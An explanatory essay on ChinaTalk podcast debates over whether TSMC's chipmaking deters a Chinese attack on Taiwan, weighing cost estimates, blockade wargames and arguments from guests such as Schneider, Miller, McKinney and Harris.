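# ChinaTalk's debates on TSMC and Taiwan's silicon shield

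## ChinaTalk and the idea of a silicon shield

ChinaTalk is an American newsletter and podcast about China, technology and war. Since 2022 its host, Jordan Schneider, and various guests have debated the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's importance as a chipmaker protects it because an attack would do too much harm to China and the rest of the world. Taiwan governs itself and lies about 100 miles off the Chinese coast. China considers it Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The debate is about whether the factories that make the world's best chips help defend the island or are merely exposed to attack.

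### What TSMC does

Most of the chips at issue come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design and sells none of its own. The industry calls such a company a foundry and its factories fabs. Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm are TSMC customers, and they rely on foundries rather than their own fabs to make their main processors. Nvidia, for example, designs the processors that train and run many of the largest AI models, and TSMC manufactures them.

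American chip designers have benefited greatly from having TSMC make their chips. Hassan Khan, who holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy, made this point in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* and gave AMD as the clearest example. AMD had trailed Intel for years, but it overtook Intel on performance after moving its leading-edge production (chips made with the newest manufacturing processes) to TSMC.

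Moving away from TSMC is hard. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the CHIPS Program Office, which hands out US government subsidies for new fabs, explained why in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*. Memory chips follow common standards, so a computer maker can buy roughly interchangeable parts from any of three big producers. Processors have no shared manufacturing standard, so Apple cannot give one design to TSMC, Samsung and Intel and switch among them. In practice, Kim said, a second source for AMD or Nvidia means making one chip model at one foundry and a different model at another. Once a new fab is built, qualifying a graphics processor there takes another two to three years. A leading-edge fab also costs so much up front that one large cluster makes chips more cheaply than several scattered ones.

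Chip designers also have to consider yield, the share of chips from a production run that work. If they move to a foundry with lower yield, they have to pay for more silicon to get the same number of working chips. Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, told ChinaTalk that TSMC's "magic" lay in reaching very high yields on processes that everyone else finds difficult, though he gave Samsung some credit too. TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, the work of joining several chips into a single unit. Todd Fisher, the CHIPS office's founding chief investment officer, said in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026) that the company "broadly owns it now".

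TSMC's and Taiwan's shares of chip production depend on which chips are counted. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, a 2026 chapter on Taiwan's chip diplomacy, Roger Chifeng Liu puts Taiwan at about a fifth of the world's total chip output but 90 to 92 percent of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, meaning processors made on technology below 10 nanometers. (The industry labels each generation of its technology in nanometers, and smaller numbers are newer.) *Defending Taiwan*, a June 2026 podcast from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 90 percent. Eyck Freymann of Stanford's Hoover Institution, interviewed the same year in *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, says TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips and 99 percent of those used to train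 the most capable ("frontier") AI models.

Those last two are probably not independent counts, since Freymann was also a guest on the FDD podcast, and neither defines "most advanced". Liu's numbers draw on a US government estimate from 2023. TSMC has meanwhile started making 4-nanometer chips in Arizona, so the company's share and Taiwan's share are no longer quite the same. Nine-tenths is still a fair working figure for leading-edge chips, but it is badly wrong for chips in general. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2022 episode also overstated TSMC's overall share, putting it at over half of the world's semiconductors. That figure is about right for contract manufacturing but far too high for all chips, many of which come from companies that run their own fabs.

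### Where the term comes from, and two ways a shield could work

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the phrase "silicon shield" around 2000 and wrote a book about it, *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*. Liu's chapter dates the book to 2021, which looks like a later edition or a mistake. The chapter treats Addison's idea as an early one that later debates took up. It describes his thesis as being about computer hardware in general, which Taiwan was best known for at the turn of the century, long before AI chips became part of the debate.

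As Liu summarizes it, Addison argued that the United States and other rich countries depended on Taiwanese electronics, so they had strong reasons to prevent any assault that would interrupt the supply. Others use the phrase differently. Wisconsin School of Business' *TSMC's Silicon Shield* bases the shield on the catastrophe that a halt in chip production would bring on China and the global economy, and puts China first among the victims. Much of the argument about the shield gets muddled because people switch between these two mechanisms.

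In the first mechanism, China holds back because it needs the chips itself. Leaders in Beijing expect that an attack would stop the fabs and leave Chinese manufacturers short of chips, and they decide that taking the island is not worth it. This works only if China depends on TSMC, cannot capture the fabs in working order, and has leaders who care enough about the loss. China does depend on TSMC, though only partly. "They use TSMC too," Breckenfeld said of the Chinese in 2022, and in early 2026 Schneider still described the phone maker Xiaomi as dependent on TSMC for its flagship models. But US export controls already keep many of the best AI chips out of Chinese hands, so the threat of losing those chips cannot deter an attack.

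In the second mechanism, Addison's, China holds back because others would defend Taiwan to keep their own chip supply. This depends on whether the United States and its allies need TSMC, whether they would fight over it, and whether Beijing believes they would. It matters little whether Chinese factories need it. Dean Ball, who had recently left a White House job, described something like this in August 2025 on another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*. ChinaTalk's listeners heard Schneider's paraphrase, in which the strategy was to make Taiwan's chip industry so indispensable that it guaranteed international interest in the island's security.

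Both mechanisms are forms of deterrence, which means preventing an action by making whoever would take it expect to lose more than they gain. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, the guests in ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, distinguish constraints, which are things outside a state that limit what it can do, such as an opposing navy, from restraints, which are a state's reasons for choosing not to do what it could, such as the trade it would lose. McKinney's example was a car that can supposedly do 120 miles an hour and a driver who would rather not kill anyone or go to jail. The first mechanism is purely a restraint. The second starts as another country's interest and, if tested, would become a constraint in the form of foreign warships. Nicholas Welch, the ChinaTalk editor who cohosted the interview, listed Taiwan's chipmaking among the restraints, which fits the first mechanism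 better than the second, Addison's.

The distinction matters because the two mechanisms could weaken separately. If Chinese foundries caught up with TSMC, the first would fade and the second would be largely unaffected. If the United States reshored enough production to do without Taiwan, the second would fade, but China would be as dependent as before. People outside ChinaTalk also disagree about whether the shield is getting stronger or weaker. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) suggests that closer ties between American and Taiwanese companies could reinforce it. CSET's *Taiwan's Flagship Chip Maker Charts a Future Beyond Taiwan* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 Wall Street Journal article on how TSMC's growth abroad challenges the idea that chips alone protect the island.

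### How ChinaTalk works

Schneider founded and edits ChinaTalk. He has a history degree from Yale and a master's in economics from Peking University, and worked earlier at the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater, according to ChinaTalk's About page. His biography in the notes to *Second Breakfast* (2025) also lists spells at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Kwai, a Chinese video company. The podcast is about nine years old and has passed 500 episodes. The outlet has a small staff of editors and analysts and now calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet". Schneider claims in his pitch to advertisers that its readers include White House officials, congressional staff and more than a thousand journalists.

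ChinaTalk has received grants from funders including the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, the Washington think tank CSIS, the US-Japan Foundation, and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic needs a great deal of compute (processing power for training and running AI models), so it has a stake in where chips are made and who may buy them. There is no sign that this shaped what anyone said about Taiwan.

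A typical ChinaTalk episode is a long interview. Schneider, sometimes with a cohost, talks to one or two guests for about an hour. The audio goes out on the podcast feed, and an edited transcript follows in the newsletter, often under a different title and sometimes weeks later. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also carries the podcast but disclaims any editorial control on its *ChinaTalk* page. Nobody reviews the claims before they air, and the speakers joke, exaggerate and quote from memory. The transcripts show how well-placed people reason when an informed host pushes back, but other sources are better for figures.

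In the summer of 2025 Schneider added a defense series called *Second Breakfast*, a nod to *The Lord of the Rings*. Unlike the interviews, it brings back the same few people each time to argue about the news. It became weekly in September 2025. The name WarTalk first appears in ChinaTalk's episode list on March 16, 2026, on a conversation about AI and nuclear weapons, and the whole series used it from April 10. WarTalk was still running in November 2026.

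### The episodes and the people in them

Six items carry most of the debate, or bear directly on it:

- August 9, 2022: in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* (2022), Breckenfeld and Khan described what the world would lose along with Taiwan's chip industry.
- June 3, 2024: in ChinaTalk's *Is there still time to deter WWIII?* (2024), which the newsletter titled *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, McKinney and Harris argued that the things holding China back had decayed.
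- August 24, 2025: on *Second Breakfast*, Schneider and three cohosts took up Ball's remark and rejected the silicon shield, in a conversation that the newsletter published on September 30 as ChinaTalk's *Launching our Defense Podcast!*
- Early 2026: Kim and the historian Chris Miller discussed how much dependence on foreign chips a country can live with.
- February 17, 2026: Fisher and Mike Schmidt, who had directed the CHIPS office, looked back on their effort to bring fabs to the United States.
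- Mid-2026: in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the former Pentagon official Randy Schriver answered questions about what deters Beijing.

The 2022 guests knew chips, but neither claimed any special knowledge of Chinese strategy. They discussed what losing Taiwan's chips would cost, not whether that cost would stop anyone. Breckenfeld worked for the American semiconductor industry's trade association, which had lobbied for the CHIPS and Science Act. President Biden signed the act the day the episode came out. A grim account of life without Taiwan could help the case for subsidies, which is a reason to check the numbers but hardly a reason to dismiss the engineering. Khan later worked with Kim on how the CHIPS office should judge applications.

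McKinney and Harris study war, and had probably thought harder than any other guests about using chips for deterrence. McKinney is an assistant professor at the Air War College, a school for officers in Alabama, and speaks for himself, not the Air Force. Harris teaches at Colorado State University. In 2021 they made the "broken nest" proposal, which was to deter an invasion by threatening to destroy Taiwan's fabs. Their monograph *Deterrence Gap* (2024) had just been published, and its summary rates the likelihood of a Chinese attack in the next decade as high unless Taipei and Washington take urgent steps.

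The August 2025 panel was a group of veterans with strong opinions. Justin McIntosh is a former Green Beret. Eric Robinson is a lawyer who served in the Army and worked at the National Counterterrorism Center. Tony Stark, presumably a pen name, is another Army veteran who writes the newsletter *Breaking Beijing*. He used to work for Congress, where he helped push Wall Street to consider what a war would do to its investments. Schneider had made up his own mind, writing "I don't buy Silicon Shield" in his notes for the episode. Ball was absent, and nobody on the panel took his side. The episode is therefore good evidence of why people with military experience distrust the idea, but without a capable advocate, it was a poor test of the idea itself.

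The 2026 guests mostly come from industrial policy. Miller wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, and teaches at Tufts University. Kim served at the US International Trade Commission and worked at Qualcomm and the Korean memory maker SK hynix before he returned to government to join the CHIPS office. He is now at TechInsights, which takes chips apart and analyzes them. Schmidt and Fisher were assessing the results of a program they had run, so a harsh judgment would have been surprising. All four can say how quickly production might move and at what price, but none of them came on to discuss whether China will attack.

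Schriver handled Indo-Pacific security at the Pentagon in the first Trump administration. He chairs a think tank, the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security, and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He has long favored arming Taiwan. McIntosh, Stark and Schneider questioned him along with Bryan Clark, a retired Navy officer at the Hudson Institute. When Stark asked which activities could affect decisions in Beijing, Schriver didn't mention chips. He talked about weapons for Taiwan, the dispersal of American forces, and above all the prospect of a coalition that would fight or impose sanctions.

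## The case that Taiwan's chips help deter an attack

In the 2022 episode of ChinaTalk, Breckenfeld argued that "to invade Taiwan is to destroy the value that it provides", because that value lies in its workforce. Ukraine, by contrast, has farmland and natural gas, so he said its land would be worth having even if everyone on it moved away. He thought a country that lost its fabs could rebuild them more easily than it could train another workforce like Taiwan's, and he called that training "a generational effort".

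### Why force would not win TSMC

An occupying army might capture the buildings and machines, but it would still need people who could run them well. Breckenfeld thought China would have to win the "hearts and minds" of TSMC's engineers, and Schneider doubted that those who stayed would be eager to work for a state-owned company. Khan said TSMC finds it hard to spread its skills even when it wants to. The company's leaders had said its knowledge is centered in Taiwan. An engineer who flies to Arizona to fix a problem loses two days and arrives jet-lagged, and video calls work less well than meeting in person. If TSMC struggles to transfer its know-how to a friendly country, an occupier is unlikely to extract it by force.

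TSMC also depends on foreign engineers. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, has teams next to TSMC's fabs, and other equipment makers do much the same. Breckenfeld did not believe ASML would keep sending engineers after a Chinese takeover. Khan expected many Taiwanese to find it difficult to leave, but thought suppliers' foreign staff would go and take their expertise to fabs in other countries. Those countries would benefit only after a delay, while Taiwan's industry would suffer "irreparable damage".

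Breckenfeld and Khan expected the industry to collapse without anyone deciding to destroy it. That is easier to believe than McKinney and Harris's broken nest proposal, which relies on a threat that Taiwan would have to carry out against its own industry. Breckenfeld thought owning TSMC was "not in the cards" for China, but that destroying it was well within China's power, through cyberattacks or damage to the power grid as well as invasion.

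### From a worthless prize to deterrence

This supports the version of the shield in which China holds back to protect its own chip supply. If Chinese companies buy TSMC's chips and China cannot take TSMC's abilities by force, a war would leave China with fewer chips. That deters an attack only if leaders in Beijing care enough about the loss.

A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) in February identifies the Chinese companies with the most to lose. Phone makers including Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor could suffer because TSMC makes most of the processors they buy from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Huawei is partly insulated because it has built its own supply chain.

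The argument is weakest on whether Beijing cares enough about the chips to be deterred. If China cannot capture TSMC in working order, it loses one possible motive for invading, but that was never its main motive. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed. The Bloomberg report describes unification as central to Xi Jinping's legacy and to the Communist Party's claim to rule, and a leader who wants the island for those reasons might accept losing the chips. It is also unclear whether chips explain the peace so far. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, credit the prospect of American military intervention and Beijing's political hopes about the Taiwanese public.

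The most defensible version of the argument is therefore that chips give Beijing another reason to avoid a war that would already be dangerous and expensive. That reason could matter if the decision was close, even if it would not outweigh the wish for unification on its own.

A passage by Ci Jiwei, a professor in Hong Kong, also offers a reply to the objection that Beijing will always put politics ahead of economics. Welch read it out in *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)*, the second half of ChinaTalk's 2024 interview with McKinney and Harris. Ci argues that a Western government can treat an economic crisis as a market failure, but the Chinese Communist Party claims to be in charge of everything, so any economic crisis is directly a political one. If Ci is right, a deep recession would threaten the Party's rule, which unification is supposed to strengthen.

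### The $5 trillion estimate

Schneider, who rejects the silicon shield, made a similar point in the same interview. He thought China would need to be very confident of success before it acted. He said that regardless of who had the better fighter jets, "the biggest downside is still the multi-trillion-dollar economic losses". He meant all the losses from a war, but most estimates of these depend heavily on chips. Before attacking Kyiv, Putin convinced himself that he would win quickly, and Schneider thought Beijing would find that hard to do.

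That includes the "$5 trillion price tag" that ChinaTalk puts on a blockade of Taiwan at the top of the interview. The figure comes from Bloomberg Economics, the financial news company's research arm. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), a note from a Japanese bank, credits Bloomberg with estimates of $5 trillion for a blockade and $10 trillion for a war. Bloomberg's January 2024 article, which ran in the Connecticut newspaper The Day as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, gives the blockade figure as 5 percent of world GDP, or about $5 trillion if world output is roughly $100 trillion.

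Bloomberg's economists assumed that the blockade would last a year and that no Taiwanese chips would get out. They assumed production would fall in every industry that uses chips, by 60 percent for smartphones and other advanced electronics and by 35 percent for cars, home electronics and other products that use older chips. They then estimated the damage to other industries, such as the metal producers that supply car factories. They also included tariffs between China and the American side and a shock to financial markets, but the missing chips did the most damage.

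Bloomberg updated the estimates in 2026. The table shows how much lower GDP would be in the first year.

| | Blockade (2024 estimate) | Blockade (2026 estimate) | War (2024 estimate) | War (2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5% | 5.3% | 10.2% | 9.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 11% |
| United States | 3.3% | 3.2% | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| Taiwan | 12.2% | 12.5% | 40% | 40% |

ChinaTalk's one-line version leaves out Bloomberg's assumption that the blockade lasts a year. Bloomberg chose that length for simplicity, and its 2026 report says someone would break or lift a full blockade much sooner. A shorter blockade, or one that let some chips through, would cost less. The assumption that production falls in line with chip supply could also be wrong. Production might fall less if manufacturers found substitutes, or more if a single missing chip stopped a whole product. In the extreme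 case, where every industry that needs logic chips shuts down, Bloomberg's 2024 estimate of a war's cost rises from 10.2 to 14 percent of world GDP.

Deterrence depends on how much China would lose, not on the world's total loss. The blockade estimate supports the case for a shield, since China would lose nearly three times as large a share of its GDP as the United States. The war estimate is less encouraging, because China's expected loss fell by about a third between the two reports. That drop doesn't directly measure falling dependence on Taiwan, because Bloomberg also changed how it modeled trade and assumed in the newer version that China would stop exporting its own chips, which would cushion its factories. Still, a Chinese planner who read both reports would see a smaller expected loss from war in the second.

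In 2024, Bloomberg's economists reached a conclusion close to the silicon shield argument, that a crisis would cost everyone so much that all sides had a strong incentive to avoid one. In 2026, they still thought Beijing probably saw an all-out attack as too risky, because American forces might defeat it and a failed invasion would be a catastrophe for the Party.

### Persuading the allies

On his ChinaTalk defense series in August 2025, Schneider also conceded that telling the world about a "double-digit" blow to global GDP could make Japan and the Philippines more committed to preventing a war. "Sure, I buy that," he said, then explained why he would still rank economic costs well below military strength.

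Bloomberg's estimates support him, at least on Japan. In its 2026 war scenario, Japan loses 14.7 percent of GDP and South Korea 23 percent, both far more than the United States. China's losses also depend on these allies. Bloomberg's 2024 war estimate assumes that Washington gets its allies to join in severe sanctions, so if they stayed out, China would lose less than the table shows. Convincing Tokyo of how much it could lose is therefore one way to make the threat of heavy losses for China more believable.

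### What Dean Ball said

Schneider raised the subject because of Ball's remark, which he took to describe an explicit strategy of the US government. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, where Ball made the remark, the host, Nathan Labenz, had asked about Taiwan's strategy. Labenz suggested that Taiwan had to share enough technology to remain a good friend of the United States, but not so much that the United States would no longer need to defend it.

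Ball answered that the Taiwanese were investing heavily in the United States and valued having production in more than one place, but he also spoke of a silicon shield for the island. He said the subject was outside his expertise. He expected the United States to be able to make enough chips to meet its own demand by the early 2030s, and he wanted it to retake the lead in advanced chipmaking.

In that exchange, Ball attributed the silicon shield to Taipei, and the American policy he described would weaken it by making the United States less dependent on Taiwan. His interview is therefore poor evidence that Washington has adopted a silicon shield strategy. He did think production of older types of chip would be harder to move to the United States, and he warned that losing access to them could "shut down civilization". American dependence might last longer for these cheap chips than for advanced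 ones.

### Thompson's plan to make China need TSMC again

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, thinks Washington has been weakening the silicon shield by reducing China's need for TSMC. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in February 2025, he argued that China has a powerful incentive to leave Taiwan alone for as long as it needs the company. Washington acted against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and barred Huawei from TSMC in 2020, and China responded by putting more effort into its own chips. Huawei now gets its AI chips from SMIC, China's leading foundry. Meanwhile, the American AI industry has come to depend completely on TSMC.

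Thompson proposed to reverse this. The United States would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. It would also close the loopholes that let Chinese foundries buy Western chipmaking equipment. SMIC relies on that equipment for its better chips, so it would fall further behind, and Chinese companies would gradually return to TSMC. An attack on Taiwan would then once again cut them off from their best supplier. Washington would use the time to subsidize fabs at home.

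He also worried that the restrictions could provoke an attack if they worked. He argued that China has had good reason to wait because its military position improves every year. If the United States were about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI while China was shut out, waiting would become dangerous for China, and Taiwan's fabs would be the obvious target. He repeated the point in Stratechery in 2026, adding that China could destroy the fabs with missiles without invading.

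The main objection is that the plan would give China the computing power that export controls are meant to deny it. Thompson admits that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", but he answers that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already built excellent models despite the controls, so cutting China off may not be possible. Even so, the exchange looks uneven, because China would get better chips at once, while the benefit to Taiwan would depend on Chinese companies becoming reliant on TSMC over several years and on Xi caring about it.

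Beijing might also refuse to become dependent. In the August 2025 discussion, McIntosh said that China wanted 70 percent of its chips to come from Huawei and SMIC. He was criticizing a different American idea, getting China "addicted" to second-rate chips, but the same objection applies here. Thompson is probably right that Huawei would choose TSMC if it could. But Chinese leaders have seen Washington cut Huawei off once, and could reasonably order companies to keep buying from SMIC in case it happened again. The United States would then have helped Chinese AI without making Taiwan any safer.

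### Taiwan's appeal to Washington

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, made his government's current case in "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan", published in *Foreign Affairs* on November 3, 2026. As Voice of America (2026) reported, he argued that the United States is competing with China for dominance in "superintelligence", his term for advanced AI, and cannot win without Taiwan. He borrowed Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's description of AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin wrote that the United States needs an advantage in every layer and needs Taiwan to get it. His June op-ed, *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (2026), uses the same comparison and warns that the whole system collapses if one layer is missing.

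This is close to Addison's original idea that other countries protect Taiwan because they need what it makes. Lin had good reason to aim it at Washington. President Trump has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" America's chip industry, and Lin replied that Taiwan had helped sustain America's lead by manufacturing what American companies design. Trump had also cast doubt on American support more directly by suggesting, according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026), that a large arms package for Taiwan could depend on the state of relations with China.

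The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use American dependence on Taiwan's chips to build a business case for the island's stability, both at home and with Beijing. The State Department's response to Lin was friendlier than Trump's remarks, but the statement that Voice of America quoted was about trade and investment, not defense. It singled out TSMC's decision in July to raise its planned U.S. investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion, which would help make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

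## The case that chips do not deter Beijing and may raise the risk

In ChinaTalk's August 2025 defense discussion, Schneider pointed out a contradiction in American policy. Washington hoped the world's dependence on TSMC would make war less likely, yet it was pressing the company to build fabs in America and preparing to take a stake in Intel. He said a government that wanted the strongest possible silicon shield would let Intel fail.

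### Where chips rank among deterrents

Schneider's main objection was that even a strong shield would not deter much. He thought the best deterrent is a powerful military and an enemy who is completely convinced that you will use it, and he put economic entanglement at "tier 4 or tier 5". That still gives entanglement some weight, so the newsletter's headline, which called the shield fake, went further than his argument on air. His ranking is compatible with the modest case for the shield, in which chips matter only if Beijing's decision is close.

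Two former Pentagon officials who came on the show in 2026, Ely Ratner and Schriver, also left chips out when they discussed what deters Beijing. Ratner, who handled Indo-Pacific security under Biden, said Xi was held back by politics in the United States and Taiwan, corruption in his own military, and the balance of forces across the strait. Nobody asked either man about chips, so the omission is only weak evidence. But Schriver clearly thinks economic losses can deter, since he wanted Beijing to fear swift European sanctions and the closure of the Malacca Strait, a shipping route that China depends on. Governments would have to choose to impose those losses, whereas the losses from a halt at the fabs would follow automatically.

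### Does trade prevent wars?

Schneider said that deterrence through economic ties had failed throughout history. He cited the Peloponnesian War, in which Athens fought its trading partners Megara and Corinth. Stark agreed that economic interdependence had no good record of preventing war. He compared the silicon shield to the scene in *Blazing Saddles* in which a man holds a gun to his own head and threatens to shoot if anyone moves.

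Athens is an awkward example of trade failing to keep the peace. Shortly before the Peloponnesian War, it barred Megara's merchants from the ports of its empire, and the ban became one of the grievances that led to the fighting. That looks closer to Thompson's warning about what might happen if Washington cuts China off from TSMC.

In an interview with Soh (2022), *Chris Miller on the Politics of Semiconductors in U.S.-China Competition*, Miller pointed out that Russia invaded Ukraine even though Russia was Europe's biggest gas supplier and Europe was Russia's biggest customer. He concluded that the evidence that interdependence brings peace was weaker than people tend to assume, though he accepted that it can create incentives for peace in some cases.

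Statistical studies disagree on whether trade prevents conflict. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that traded more with each other between 1950 and 1985 had fewer military disputes. In a 1996 article covering 1870 to 1938, Katherine Barbieri found that very heavy interdependence was associated with more disputes. Both studies looked at overall trade between pairs of countries, which is a poor stand-in for dependence on one company's chips. Schneider and Stark are right that trade does not guarantee peace, but they go too far in saying that it has never worked, because a list of wars leaves out any that trade prevented.

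### Who would fight for TSMC?

Stark's other argument came from his time working for Congress, when he tried to warn Wall Street about a war over Taiwan. He had hoped investors would then press for policies to prevent one. Instead, he said, people decided "to de-risk their investments, but not de-risk policy".

This is one man's recollection, but the incentive he describes is real. An investor can sell shares or find another supplier without waiting for a government to act, and gets the whole benefit. Lobbying for deterrence is slower, and everyone else shares the benefit. Lin's appeal to Washington runs the same risk, because Americans who accept that their AI industry depends on Taiwan may try to reduce that dependence.

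Robinson doubted that others would fight for TSMC. He said people talk about Taiwan as if it were Arrakis, the planet in *Dune* that is the only source of a drug the whole galaxy needs. He thought other countries could copy what Taiwan does, and that "the world is not going to war for Taiwan".

His argument about the copying was weak. Stark answered that replacing TSMC would take about a decade, and was alarmed that anyone might be telling the government otherwise. McIntosh recalled Intel executives telling him they could replace much of TSMC's production within months, and he plainly didn't believe them. Such boasts could still weaken the shield if Beijing took them seriously.

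Robinson's political judgment is better supported. At the July event recorded in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more limited American military role abroad, argued that the United States should keep its forces out of a war over Taiwan. She acknowledged the problem with semiconductors but thought the country could get around it through investment. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute disagreed with her about Taiwan, but didn't base her argument on chips either. She worried about what China would do next if it could redraw borders without consequences. If Americans do fight for Taiwan, it will probably be for reasons like Eaglen's, with chips as an additional argument.

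### A blockade that lets the chips out

Schneider also thought Beijing could get around the shield. He asked whether America would go to war, or break a blockade, over semiconductor exports. "If China's smart, they just let the chips out," he said, and then perhaps Americans wouldn't care. If other countries would defend Taiwan only to protect their chip supply, Beijing could pressure the island without interrupting that supply.

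Fabs need electricity, and Taiwan makes most of its electricity from imported fuel. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 wargames of a Chinese blockade that CSIS ran to see how much cargo would get through and what would happen on the island. Natural gas ran out in about ten days. Without resupply, coal lasted seven weeks and oil twenty. At the launch, the project's leaders said that with no resupply at all, electricity would fall to 20 percent of normal by the ninth week, enough only for emergency services. All manufacturing stops at that level, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

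China would therefore have to let fuel into Taiwan to keep chip exports flowing. But energy is Taiwan's weakest point, and cutting it off is the main way a blockade could force Taipei to give in. Beijing could allow in just enough fuel for the fabs, but the Taiwanese government would decide who got the power. It might keep homes and hospitals running instead, or hold back chips so that other countries felt the crisis too.

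The idea works better for a quarantine, in which China would let most ships through but insist on the right to inspect them. Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the CSIS audience that Beijing could present this as enforcing its own law on its own territory. He suggested that a supposed violation of Chinese rules on making or exporting chips could be the pretext. Fuel and chips could keep moving with China's permission. Schriver told ChinaTalk in 2026 that a blockade or "soft blockade" was far more likely than an invasion. China had just announced a permanent coast guard patrol east of Taiwan, and its ships were already questioning commercial vessels by radio.

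Kavanagh's comments support Schneider. She expected a blockade to stay on the front page for perhaps a week, after which it would be much harder to rally the public for a costly fight. But Beijing might not be able to keep a blockade that quiet. In most of the five CSIS games in which players could escalate freely, each side answered the other with small escalations, and two of the games ended in general war. The games mainly varied how much force each side used, not which cargo China let pass, so they test Schneider's idea only indirectly. But they suggest that a mild blockade could easily become a severe one, and then the fabs would lose power even if Beijing did not want that.

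Even a blockade that spared the chips would cost China something. CSIS's study *Scared Strait* concludes that any Taiwan crisis would impose substantial costs on China, and that many of the economic effects would begin before any fighting.

### Miller's worry that chips would deter Washington

Miller has been on ChinaTalk several times, usually to discuss export controls and the chip industry. *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, for example, is largely about how much processing power China can get. He gave his clearest views on the shield elsewhere.

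In the 2022 interview with Soh, Miller granted that the damage to chip supplies might deter a massive amphibious invasion, but he didn't think a war was most likely to start that way. He imagined China seizing a small uninhabited island in the strait without bloodshed, much as Russia had taken Crimea in 2014. Washington would then have to decide whether to remove the Chinese troops by force, knowing that a war could cut off the world's best chips. In that case, Miller said, Taiwan's economic importance "deters the U.S. from coming to Taiwan's help".

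This is probably the best argument that the shield could make Taiwan less safe. Both sides fear losing the chips, but that fear most deters whichever side has to start the shooting. If China can take a small step and leave the next move to the Americans, dependence on TSMC gives them a reason to accept what China has done. That dependence could also turn other countries against Taiwan. CSIS's recommendations aim partly to discourage governments from pressing Taipei to submit in the hope that trade will quickly resume. A government desperate for chips would be an obvious candidate to apply that pressure.

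Miller was less definite in CFR's *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, an interview given while Tsai Ing-wen was Taiwan's president. Tsai had called chips a silicon shield. Miller hoped she was right but wasn't sure, and he thought her efforts to strengthen Taiwan's defenses were a smarter bet. He expected semiconductors to figure in an American president's decision whether to fight, but noted that the U.S. commitment to Taiwan was older than the industry.

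### Why McKinney and Harris would not rely on restraint

McKinney and Harris also put more weight on the military side. In their 2024 interview with ChinaTalk, McKinney said that from the mid-1950s until about 2004 China could not have invaded Taiwan, because its fleet would have sunk in the strait. The United States had a defense treaty with Taiwan from 1954, patrolled the strait, stationed troops and later nuclear weapons on the island, and twice threatened China with nuclear war. Taiwan's own air force was formidable, and in 1958 it became the first to shoot down enemy planes with guided missiles. These were all constraints, because they limited what China could do regardless of what its leaders wanted.

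McKinney argued that most of these constraints had weakened. By his account, Taiwan's air force was superior to China's until 2004 and has changed little since, while China has acquired stealth fighters, modern air defenses and missiles that can sink aircraft carriers. Taiwan also cut its defense spending from more than 5 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s to below 2 percent, before recently raising it.

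Welch said that deterrence now depended almost entirely on restraints, including Taiwan's chipmaking and China's hopes for trade. The timing raises doubts about the shield. McKinney dated the technological interdependence between China and Taiwan to the 2000s, just as the military balance was turning. Miller told UnHerd, a British website, that TSMC expanded in Taiwan while America's military advantage there was shrinking, and he blamed Washington for letting deterrence weaken.

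Restraints on Beijing can also weaken over time. In 1984 Deng Xiaoping said peaceful unification might take a hundred years or even a thousand. McKinney interpreted a 2021 Communist Party resolution as setting a 2049 deadline, though he wasn't sure the Party meant it.

Harris thought Taiwan had been wrong to rely on Chinese leaders' self-restraint, partly because it is hard to see whether deterrence is working. If China doesn't attack this year, the reason might be the chips, the American navy, or that Xi had no intention of attacking. Taiwan's leaders can't tell which deterrent they could safely do without, so Harris wanted as many layers as possible. He said it is prudent to keep the "external locks" even if economic interdependence seems to be working.

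So Harris was arguing that depending on chips is unwise, which is a weaker claim than saying they don't deter. The shield's critics face the same difficulty he describes, since Schneider cannot show that chips have made no difference. McKinney tried to make his and Harris's argument easier to test by listing nine indicators that could prove it wrong. In the interview he described several, none about chips, including whether Chinese commentators are still optimistic about peaceful unification and whether China is building the ships an invasion would need.

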